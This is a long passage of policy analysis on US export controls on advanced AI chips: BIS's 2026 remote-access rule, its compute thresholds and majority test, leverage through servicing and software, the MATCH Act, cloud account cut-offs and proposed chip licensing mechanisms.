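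According to NPR, the Trump administration resisted new rules of this kind until the Megaspeed affair, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department called the previous administration's worldwide scheme "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The November rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to that controversy, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This history gives data-centre operators some reason to wonder how long the policy will last, though it does not make the argument about renting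 wrong.

### How BIS moved from buyers to renters

For many years BIS did not regulate cloud computing. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The wording that BIS now relies on comes from its October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, whose stated purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain technology that would modernise its military. Under § 744.23(a)(3), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they are "for an entity" that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The plainest case is the overseas subsidiary of a Chinese group. But a chip that Nvidia sells to a Malaysian operator could also be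 said to be "for" a Chinese customer, if the operator bought it to serve that one customer. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly cover delivering computing power as a service, and much of the industry assumed that it did not.

In a May 2025 document, BIS warned that merely using advanced chips made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend series, could violate General Prohibition 10. The warning covered chips that data centres already had. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) concluded that, to comply, a data centre would have to stop using such chips until the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorised them.

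BIS gave its warning about training AI models for D:5 companies in a policy statement issued at the same time. The warning covered chips a cloud provider already had as well as new supplies, because using installed chips for this training could be an in-country transfer. BIS also said it might place a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country, even if the company had broken no rule. BIS policy therefore already recognized, eighteen months before the remote-access rule, that a lawfully obtained chip can need new permission when its use changes. In 2025, though, this depended on a link to weapons or military intelligence, so an operator renting GPUs to a Chinese shopping company could reasonably think the warning was not meant for it.

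BIS created more confusion that month by announcing that it would not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips into the same section of the EAR as the new worldwide controls, so some sellers thought BIS had suspended the older requirement too. On 31 May 2026 BIS said it had not. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advised companies that had read the pause more broadly to review their recent transactions.

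The May 2026 guidance was strict about new sales but let bona fide data-centre operators go on using and servicing installed chips for the time being. A year earlier, BIS had warned that continued use of Huawei chips might be an offence. BIS probably treated the two cases differently because it wanted nobody to use Huawei's chips, whereas stopping the use of American chips in friendly countries would have hurt customers who had nothing to do with China.

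The guidance dealt with companies that buy chips and with those companies' owners. It did not mention renters, who came under control less than six months later, when the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November.

### What § 744.24 controls

The rule's main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. BIS attached the control to the hardware rather than to the sale of computing time to Chinese companies, so the regulated act is still an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. A person needs a licence for any of these if they know that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the total computing power of a group of chips) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country. Lawyers dispute whether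 ECRA allows BIS to control a service through the hardware in this way.

BIS did not translate 12,000,000 aggregate TPP into numbers of chips. National Law Review worked out approximate equivalents from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
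| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of the newest type listed are enough to exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold, although that allowance applied to shipments and the threshold applies to access. Because the threshold is fixed, operators will be able to rent out fewer chips below it with each faster generation.

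The threshold is based on computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer rents it. An operator that rents 750 H100s to a Chinese laboratory for a year stays just under the threshold while supplying about 6.6 million chip-hours. An operator that rents out 800 for a week exceeds it while supplying only 134,400. If BIS is worried about how much training Chinese companies can do, the threshold is a crude measure of it. But it is easy to apply, since an operator knows how many chips it has allocated to a customer and may not know how hard the customer will use them.

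BIS adds up all covered companies' access, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each take an operator past the threshold. It also combines "linked data centers", which are physically or digitally connected sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia. The sites provide about 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, but if the operator runs them as one pool, the total is about 14.2 million and the licence requirement applies. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

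Several unconnected operators could still each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without any of them passing the threshold. The company would then have thousands of chips, but they would be spread over several sites and hard to use for a single large training run. If BIS finds out, it can require a licence by notifying a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, the restricted activity (National Law Review, 2026).

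The threshold covers access "to or for" the listed companies, and BIS reads "for" broadly here too. The rule's preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, includes customers from unrestricted countries that train AI models for a D:5 company, take part in training them or provide models to such a company. (The preamble calls them "SI" models, for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) A Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s in Malaysia to build a model for a client in Shenzhen would therefore count towards the threshold, even if no one in China logs in to the data centre.

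Licence exceptions are not available unless BIS provides otherwise. An operator can still apply for a licence to serve a Chinese bank or car maker, and BIS will review applications case by case.

### Installed chips and the change of use

Section 744.24 works as a post-sale control because it covers changes in how chips already in place are used. WilmerHale reports that BIS counts a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer (in-country). If the Malaysian operator has served only local universities and then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS considers the chips transferred even though they have not moved. The operator needs a licence before renting them to that company.

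The duty applies to whoever possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that took no part in importing the chips, such as a company that bought a server hall from a bankrupt competitor. The rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the licence newly required for five countries, but still need a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer.

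BIS also removed a common exclusion for equipment assembled abroad. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Companies cannot rely on that rule for § 744.24 when they know the chips will end up in the restricted use.

Under § 744.24(e), a company that ships covered items without a licence must notify the recipient that later use above the threshold for D:5 or Macau companies will require BIS authorisation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the supplier must explain that the company using or transferring the items for that purpose has to obtain the licence. The notice also helps BIS, because a foreign operator that later changes its customers will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the rule.

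### What the seller must find out

A chip seller needs a licence under § 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under the EAR includes being aware that the use is highly probable. This gives companies a reason to avoid asking questions, which BIS tried to prevent in a note to the section. Under the note, a firm that sells servers to the Malaysian operator must be able to provide information about how the data centre checks its customers in order to show that it lacks knowledge.

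If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the seller has knowledge. The seller must then resolve the doubt before it ships or apply for a licence. This applies even if the operator says that its contracts forbid it to disclose who rents its GPUs, which may be true, since many cloud contracts promise confidentiality.

The checks must also cover direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS says in the preamble that it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. The checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Singaporean company in which a Chinese investor holds a controlling minority stake might have no Chinese parent on paper, but the operator would still have to report the investor.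 Holland & Knight reads the note to mean that control, as well as ownership, is relevant to who the ultimate parent is.

BIS makes companies collect this information because its own officials cannot see inside foreign data centres. The threat of punishment gives sellers a strong reason to ask for it, and operators who want more chips have a strong reason to answer. But the customer at the end of the chain may still lie about its owners or its work.

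### Recommendation systems and data centres on US soil

The main exclusion covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products, posts and videos. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, which rules out anything that generates new content. The data centre must provide the computing power only for such a system, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

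An operator could therefore rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese online retailer to choose which shoes to show each visitor, and need no licence under § 744.24. The exclusion would no longer apply if the retailer also used the chips to train a chatbot. GPUs suit both jobs, so the exclusion depends on the customer keeping its word and on the operator noticing if it does not. BIS presumably judged that ranking products poses little security risk and that the business was too large to license case by case.

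Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review's reading of the text. The section restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, and the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. Chips that an American company installs in Virginia have not been exported. A Chinese company that may not rent 800 H100s in Malaysia without a licence can therefore still rent them in Virginia under this section.

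Omitting data centres in the United States is hard to reconcile with the argument for the rule. If a chip's location does not matter when a Chinese company uses it to train a model in Malaysia, it should not matter in Virginia either. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia, demand its records and order it to end a service, which is a good reason to worry about it less but not to impose no limit. The limits of export law explain the omission better than any difference in security risk does.

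### Existing services and 17 February 2027

Under § 744.24(b)(3), data centres that already provided restricted access before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date if they wish to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days end on 17 February 2027.

The deadline is tight because operators must have a licence by then, not just have applied for one. BIS's usual limit for deciding an application is also 90 days, and pauses don't count towards it. An operator that applied the day after the rule took effect and had to answer one set of questions could easily still be waiting on 17 February. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS 29 days to make any changes before the deadline.

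The provision is also unclear. WilmerHale notes that it refers to "significant" computing power without defining the word, although BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. The firm also notes that the provision does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated penalty is the loss of future exports, which would worry a growing cloud company that needs new chips every year, but an operator that already has all the chips it wants could be tempted to ignore the rule.

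The 90 days do not apply to operators that begin a restricted service after 18 November. If the Malaysian operator was already renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company that day, it had until February to get a licence. If it was renting out 600 and wanted to add 200 in December, it needed permission before adding them.

### The threshold and the majority test

The 2023 rule applies alongside § 744.24. In the November preamble, BIS states that chips are "for" a Chinese or other restricted company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or is the only or main remote user of the data centre, which BIS takes to mean using "greater than 50 percent of total compute". A data centre can therefore face two tests, one based on the amount of computing power that restricted companies receive (§ 744.24) and the other on a restricted company's share of the site's computing power (the 2023 rule).

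Suppose the Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832, in one hall. If it rents 600 to a single Chinese company, their total TPP is 9,499,200, which is below the threshold, and the company uses only 30 per cent of the chips. If it rents 800, the total is 12,665,600, which is above the threshold, so the operator needs a licence under § 744.24 even though the company still uses less than half of the site. If the company rents more than 1,000, it also meets the majority test.

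A second operator has a site with 100 H100s and rents 60 of them to a Chinese company. Those 60 chips total 949,920 TPP, about 8 per cent of the threshold, so § 744.24 does not apply. But because the company uses 60 per cent of the site, BIS reads the 2023 rule as having required a licence from anyone who supplied the chips for that arrangement.

| H100s at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of site | Over the § 744.24 threshold | Over 50 per cent |
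|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 9,499,200 | 30% | No | No |
| 2,000 | 800 | 12,665,600 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 17,415,200 | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 60 | 949,920 | 60% | No | Yes |

For a single Chinese customer, the majority test is stricter than the threshold at sites with up to about 1,500 H100s, because half of such a site is still below the threshold. At larger sites, the operator passes the threshold first. Oddly, this means that renting 60 chips in a small data centre can require a licence when renting 600 in a large one does not, although the 600 are plainly more useful for training a model. The majority test makes more sense as a way to catch sham arrangements, in which a data centre exists mainly to hold chips for one customer that could not buy them itself.

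BIS's wording is also ambiguous. It describes one restricted company using more than half of the computing power. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 30 of the 100 chips, neither has a majority, and it is unclear whether BIS would add their shares together as it does under § 744.24. It is also unclear whether "total compute" means the chips reserved for a customer or the chips it uses, which can differ greatly from week to week.

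Earlier in November, Nvidia had already told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. This requirement is similar to the majority test, but an operator that met it could still breach the new threshold. For example, if the Malaysian operator rented 900 of its 2,000 H100s to Chinese companies, 55 per cent of its chips would serve other customers, but the Chinese companies would have about 14.2 million TPP.

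### The claim that the 2023 rule always covered renting

BIS presents § 744.24 as new but the majority test as existing law. In the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, it says the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the restricted company itself receives the chips or is their end user. It also says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure", a report to BIS of their own breaches. On BIS's view, a seller that shipped chips in 2024 to an operator serving mainly one Chinese customer may have broken the law at the time.

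The wording gives BIS some support. A drafter who meant only deliveries to Chinese-owned companies could have written "to an entity", and "for" naturally covers a purchase on someone else's behalf. If a Chinese company pays for 1,000 GPUs and has a Malaysian firm hold them, most people would say the GPUs are for the Chinese company. BIS's case is weaker where the operator bought the chips with its own money and later found that one Chinese customer wanted most of them.

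BIS's actions between 2023 and 2026 count against its claim. It had told cloud providers in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. When it warned them in May 2025 about training models for Chinese companies, it cited the controls on weapons and military intelligence. It would hardly have needed those controls for a data centre that mainly served a Chinese company if the 2023 rule already required a licence for the chips. In May 2026 it issued guidance on that licence requirement without mentioning renters. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the additional authority. National Law Review calls the reinterpretation retroactive, which seems a fair description of its effect on companies that had relied on the earlier advice.

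Sellers and operators now have to decide whether to come forward. Disclosing a 2024 sale gives BIS the facts it would need to bring a case, on a reading that the company may think is wrong, but a company that stays silent risks BIS learning of the sale from someone else. The decision also affects the chips, because if a shipment needed a licence and had none, General Prohibition 10 could make it an offence for anyone who knows this to repair the servers or buy them second-hand. The May 2026 assurance protected bona fide operators from having to switch off their chips because of that guidance. It is doubtful whether the assurance also protects the small operator with 60 chips rented to a Chinese company, because BIS announced the 50 per cent reading later and in a different document.

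## The case for supply as leverage: repairs, software, cloud accounts and remote shut-off

An operator that misses the February 2027 deadline risks losing future exports, but it keeps the chips it has. Some officials and members of Congress want to use this kind of threat much more. A data centre needs spare parts, software and, after a few years, newer hardware, and most of these come from American companies or companies that use American technology. A government that cannot recover a chip can still withhold the supplies that keep it useful, and advocates expect that threat to make owners follow the rules.

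A threat to cut off supply is only as strong as the loss it would cause. If BIS ordered every supplier to cut off the Malaysian operator with 2,000 H100s, all of the chips would still work the next morning.

### What a data centre would lose, and when

In the November rule, BIS threatens to refuse the next generation of chips, but this would harm an operator only slowly. A competitor with B300s can do the same calculations with fewer than a third as many chips as the Malaysian operator, using less space and electricity. A company that rents out GPUs for profit would be harmed within a year or two as prices fell, but a state-funded laboratory could tolerate old chips for longer.

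Broken hardware would cause problems sooner. In 2024 Meta's engineers reported that they had traced 220 interruptions to faulty GPUs or GPU memory during 54 days of training a large model on 16,384 H100s. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, the failure rate would be about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, without replacements, the Malaysian operator would have about 1,820 working chips after one year and 1,500 after three. Its real losses would probably be smaller, because restarting a machine clears some faults and technicians can repair servers with parts from dead ones.

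The November rule already covers some replacements. A seller that replaces one broken H100 at a data centre above the § 744.24 threshold appears to need a licence, just as it would for a new order. BIS's May 2026 guidance was less strict and did not require anyone to cut off servicing, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

A large cluster also needs switches, cables and optical transceivers, because GPUs must exchange data quickly to train one model together. Nvidia dominates the fastest links between its own chips, but an operator can buy ordinary Ethernet equipment from many companies, including Chinese ones, if it accepts a slower cluster.

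High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip, gives a government almost no leverage over a data centre, because the manufacturer seals it into the same package as the processor and nobody supplies it separately to operators. Controlling the memory gives far more leverage over chipmakers. BIS began doing so in December 2024, above a bandwidth density of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

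A licence exception for less powerful kinds of memory makes further supply depend on accounting for earlier shipments. The seller ships the memory directly to a packaging company, which joins it to the customer's processors. If the seller gets the finished chips back, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires it to account for any gap of more than 1 per cent between the memory it sent and the memory in those chips. A seller that sent 10,000 units and received 9,850, for example, may not supply that customer or packaging company again until it has resolved the difference.

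Drivers and firmware, the software that lets a computer operate its GPUs, keep running without further permission. An operator that stopped receiving updates would first lose security fixes and later compatibility with new programs. Nvidia lets anyone download many of its drivers, so it would struggle to keep them from a single company.

Many professional programs need a software key, a code that unlocks the program for a limited period, often a year. The program can stop working when the key expires. In its December 2024 rule, BIS said that it controls a key in the same way as the software or hardware the key unlocks. A supplier that needs a licence to send a program to a company on the Entity List therefore also needs one to send a key, even if the company has been using the program for years.

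Suppose a Chinese chip designer buys a program with a twelve-month key in January, when no licence is needed, and BIS lists the designer in June. The program works until the key expires, and the supplier then needs a licence to renew the key. If the supplier already had a licence for the program, that licence normally covers new keys until the licence expires, but it doesn't cover upgrades. BIS did not change its policies on keys that switch on dormant features in a product the customer already uses.

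BIS called this a clarification. It matters most to chip designers, who depend on a few American programs. Data centres are less exposed because the main tools for training AI models are free. Some paid products do expire, such as Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which lets several users share a chip and slows down without a valid licence. An operator with good engineers could do without it.

A data centre that lost all these supplies would decline over several years. Advocates of using supply as leverage have stronger evidence from chip factories, whose machines need far more maintenance than a rack of GPUs.

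### The engineers who left in October 2022

BIS's October 2022 rules required "US persons" to have a licence to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China, even if they handled nothing subject to the EAR. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies. The requirement took effect within days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of NAND memory, and pausing support for machines they had already installed. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

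YMTC kept the machines but lost many of the people who knew how to install and adjust them. In December BIS added the company to the Entity List, which also restricted its supply of parts. YMTC had still become the third-largest NAND maker by the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. It might have grown faster if the American engineers had stayed.

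BIS has since told suppliers to be more suspicious of requests for repairs. The December 2024 rule extended the restriction on US persons to more kinds of equipment, and Squire Patton Boggs notes that the restricted support includes facilitating servicing. BIS also published new warning signs, including a request to maintain a machine altered since export for a more advanced use, and a request from a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company. A supplier that ignores these signs may find it hard to claim later that it did not know whom it was helping.

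### Korean and Taiwanese plants in China

The October 2022 controls would also have affected Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. BIS gave both companies a waiver, then replaced it in 2023 with standing authorisations, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole, plans to delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). BIS has since withdrawn these authorisations, along with TSMC's, and all three companies now depend on annual licences.

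SK Hynix's 2026 licence for its plant in Dalian limited how much equipment the company could bring in, according to an October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard. The Commerce Department had not yet issued a licence for 2027. Licensing by the year gives Washington a regular opportunity to ask for something.

The companies can also make demands. According to the same report, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, wants permission to install more American tools in unused space at Dalian, and has made this a condition of building a factory in the United States. The Trump administration is pressing foreign chipmakers to build such factories, so it has a reason to agree despite its stated policy against upgrades and extra capacity in China.

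Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading their plants in China anyway. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that Samsung is converting its Xian plant to more advanced 286-layer chips and aims to make 40,000 wafers of them a month by December 2027. Both companies say they are consulting Washington closely. Reuters could not determine which licences BIS had granted, so it is unclear whether BIS relented or the companies found a way to upgrade without its approval.

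The uncertainty has hurt Samsung and SK Hynix, which have lost ground in China to YMTC. YMTC had 38.5 per cent of the country's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026. kdwalmsley's *Chips War update* relays another Reuters report that the two Korean companies were evaluating machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, in case Washington tightened its controls. Neither had tested them in its Chinese plants. If they switched, American toolmakers would lose the sales and BIS would lose its influence over the plants. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of turning export controls into "a tool", and supporters of leverage would describe them in much the same way.

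### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a much broader restriction on servicing in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bipartisan bill, introduced in April 2026, would push allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* links the bill to frustration with BIS, which had made no substantive update to its semiconductor controls since December 2024.

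The bill's main target is deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. Since 2019 the Dutch government has barred ASML from selling China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead and learned to make smaller circuits by exposing each wafer several times. SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei this way. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains that the repeated exposures wear the machines out faster and let small errors build up, so the machines need regular calibration and new parts. It puts China's imports from ASML at 343 DUV machines by early 2026 and China's own output at about five a year, a rate at which replacing all the imported machines with Chinese ones would take nearly seventy years.

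Supporters think withholding service would hurt most with these machines. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that the bill could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, also supports the bill. CNAS (2026) points out that it would spare plants in China that American or allied companies control, so a Samsung plant would not lose its engineers because of what SMIC does.

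The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give officials 90 days to identify the essential equipment and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips. They would have until the 240th day, with a possible 60-day extension, to persuade the allies that supply such equipment to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally did not, Commerce would have to extend American jurisdiction to that country's equipment and require a licence for all servicing at the listed plants. BIS would send is-informed letters to the heads of the foreign toolmakers.

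The bill would cover almost any modern machine, because a machine would qualify if it contained any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. BIS had already said in its December 2024 rule that one could presume any integrated circuit had passed through at least one qualifying American tool. The House text also suggests relying on General Prohibition 10, which fits awkwardly because it concerns items connected with a violation, and most of these machines reached China legally.

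The Senate bill was faster and harsher. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it allowed 150 days for diplomacy, with up to 90 more under certain conditions. Suppliers would then need licences for repairs and software updates, which officials would refuse as a matter of policy.

By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a third measure on chip security. They had softened the servicing provisions, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The House text had already required only a licence, but it told officials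 to certify that they were reviewing servicing requests under the same presumption of denial as sales of new machines. If the final version keeps that presumption, the softer provisions may help ASML little.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November that his government was working to stop the bill. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its sales this year to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, which is the usual estimate. It also reports that China has adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

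Opponents also doubt that a servicing ban would work, because Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* expects the machines to pass to a Chinese rival, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and extract the machines' data. The same article cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking-tool sales has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML was still servicing its machines during those years, so Chinese companies were evidently looking for alternatives without a servicing ban. A ban would speed up that search, but it would also take effect years before they could replace 343 machines, and supporters of the bill are relying on that delay.

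### Cloud accounts

Cloud providers have immediate leverage because they keep the hardware. They can end the service in minutes, and the customer has no machine to repair or copy. Microsoft cut off two state-linked customers in 2025.

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended the company's Outlook and Teams accounts. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid in full for its licences and that Microsoft had acted without notice on its own interpretation of EU sanctions. Microsoft restored the accounts by the end of the month, before the court had decided the case. Microsoft itself decided that the EU sanctions required it to cut off an Indian company's email in India,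 and then decided to restore it.

In the Israeli case, Microsoft withdrew some services under its own terms of service, and no government had publicly ordered it to do so. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and not the customer's data. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

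The unit may have lost little. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article, several weeks before the cut-off. An AI company that rents GPUs and expects to lose its account can likewise copy a half-trained model elsewhere. It would then need another provider with enough free chips, so a government would have to stop all the large providers from serving the company.

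In both cases the company had more say than any government. Officials who want to use cloud accounts as leverage would need a legal way to direct the provider, such as sanctions. They would also have to accept that other foreign customers would notice. After July 2025, even an Indian company unaware of the sanctions on Nayara could reasonably ask whose law governed its email.

### Chips that need permission to run

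A chip in a foreign data centre would be as easy to cut off as a cloud account if it needed regular permission to work. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed such a system in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security. RAND researchers described a similar idea that year, called "offline licensing".

The manufacturer would build a counter into each chip, along with a cryptographic key for checking signatures. The chip would start with an allowance, for example 90 days of use. Before the allowance ran out, the operator would send the chip's identifying code to a licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. If the authority approved, it would sign a digital licence for that chip and return it. The chip would check the signature and add to its allowance. If the allowance ran out before a valid licence arrived, the chip would slow down or stop.

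A kill switch shuts a chip down when a signal arrives, so an operator could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Disconnecting the chip would not defeat an expiring licence, because the chip would stop working unless it received a new one. The operator could deliver new licences to an isolated data centre on a memory stick, so the chips would never need an outside connection.

James Petrie, who published a design for the system in 2024, argued that manufacturers could add it to some existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year. He judged from public documents that the H100 probably already had the necessary security features, including a check that firmware is genuine and protection against reinstalling an older version. He accepted that someone with physical access to the chips might still break the system, but thought that doing so reliably for thousands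 of chips could be difficult and expensive.

An operator that suspected that a firmware update added a licence requirement could keep the old firmware, unless the supplier made the update a condition of repairs or new software. In most cases, therefore, the government would have to require the licensing mechanism before the sale, and the mechanism would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips already abroad.

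Companies have built several of the pieces. Intel sells server processors with dormant features that customers activate by buying a licence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely shut down its extreme ultraviolet machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Nvidia has announced that it will require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are but is not a tool for shutting them down. The Chip Security Act, the third measure attached to the defence bill, would require a way of tracking chips or monitoring inventories, but Eastland does not report any requirement to disable chips. No AI chip on the market is publicly known to need a government's periodic permission to run.

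In 2021 Nvidia also restricted how customers could use some of its gaming GPUs, limiting how fast they could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum so that more of them would go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 outside programmers had found a way round it on most of the others. An expiring licence on an AI chip would be better protected, but a state's intelligence services might try to break it.

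### Nvidia's case against a "kill switch"

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had none of these and should not have them.

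Reber mainly argued that hackers and hostile governments could also exploit a built-in means of disabling a chip. GPUs run hospital scanners, factories and financial systems, and whoever stole the ability to switch them off could do so everywhere at once. He recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 while planning to keep a spare key to every user's messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or erasing a phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls those. He also argued that mandatory kill switches would destroy trust in American technology. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it was trying to restart H20 sales in China that week, but that does not affect the security argument.

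Proponents reply that an expiring licence need not be secret, so buyers could refuse the purchase, and that it need not let anyone read the customer's data. They add that Nvidia's chips already accept firmware signed by Nvidia, so a thief who obtained the signing keys might already be able to do great damage. In their view, the licence would add a second dangerous key, but customers already face this kind of risk. RAND's researchers also presented the idea as an alternative to refusing exports, since buyers that BIS would otherwise turn away could receive chips with built-in limits.

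The comparison with signing keys also supports Nvidia's argument. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which other criminals soon used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. The certificates had expired and did not control GPU firmware, but the theft shows that even a well-resourced company can have its signing credentials stolen. A licensing authority could reduce the risk by dividing its key among several institutions, so that no single theft would expose the whole key.

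A government using expiring chip licences would still have to choose how long each one lasts. With seven-day licences, it could stop a misbehaving data centre within a week, but a fault or cyberattack that closed the licensing authority for eight days could stop every licensed chip in the world. One-year licences would make such accidents matter much less, but would also weaken the threat of a shut-off. Licences short enough to make a chip as easy to cut off as a cloud account would expose every honest customer to the same interruption.

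## The exporters' and operators' case: existing contracts should be honoured

Chip makers and data-centre operators want fewer controls in general, but their best argument is that new rules should not block deals that were lawful when signed. A firm that has borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to buy GPUs for one customer cannot easily adapt when a new rule stops it from serving that customer. The firm's future customers and lenders will also take the risk of such disruptions into account.

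### The money already committed

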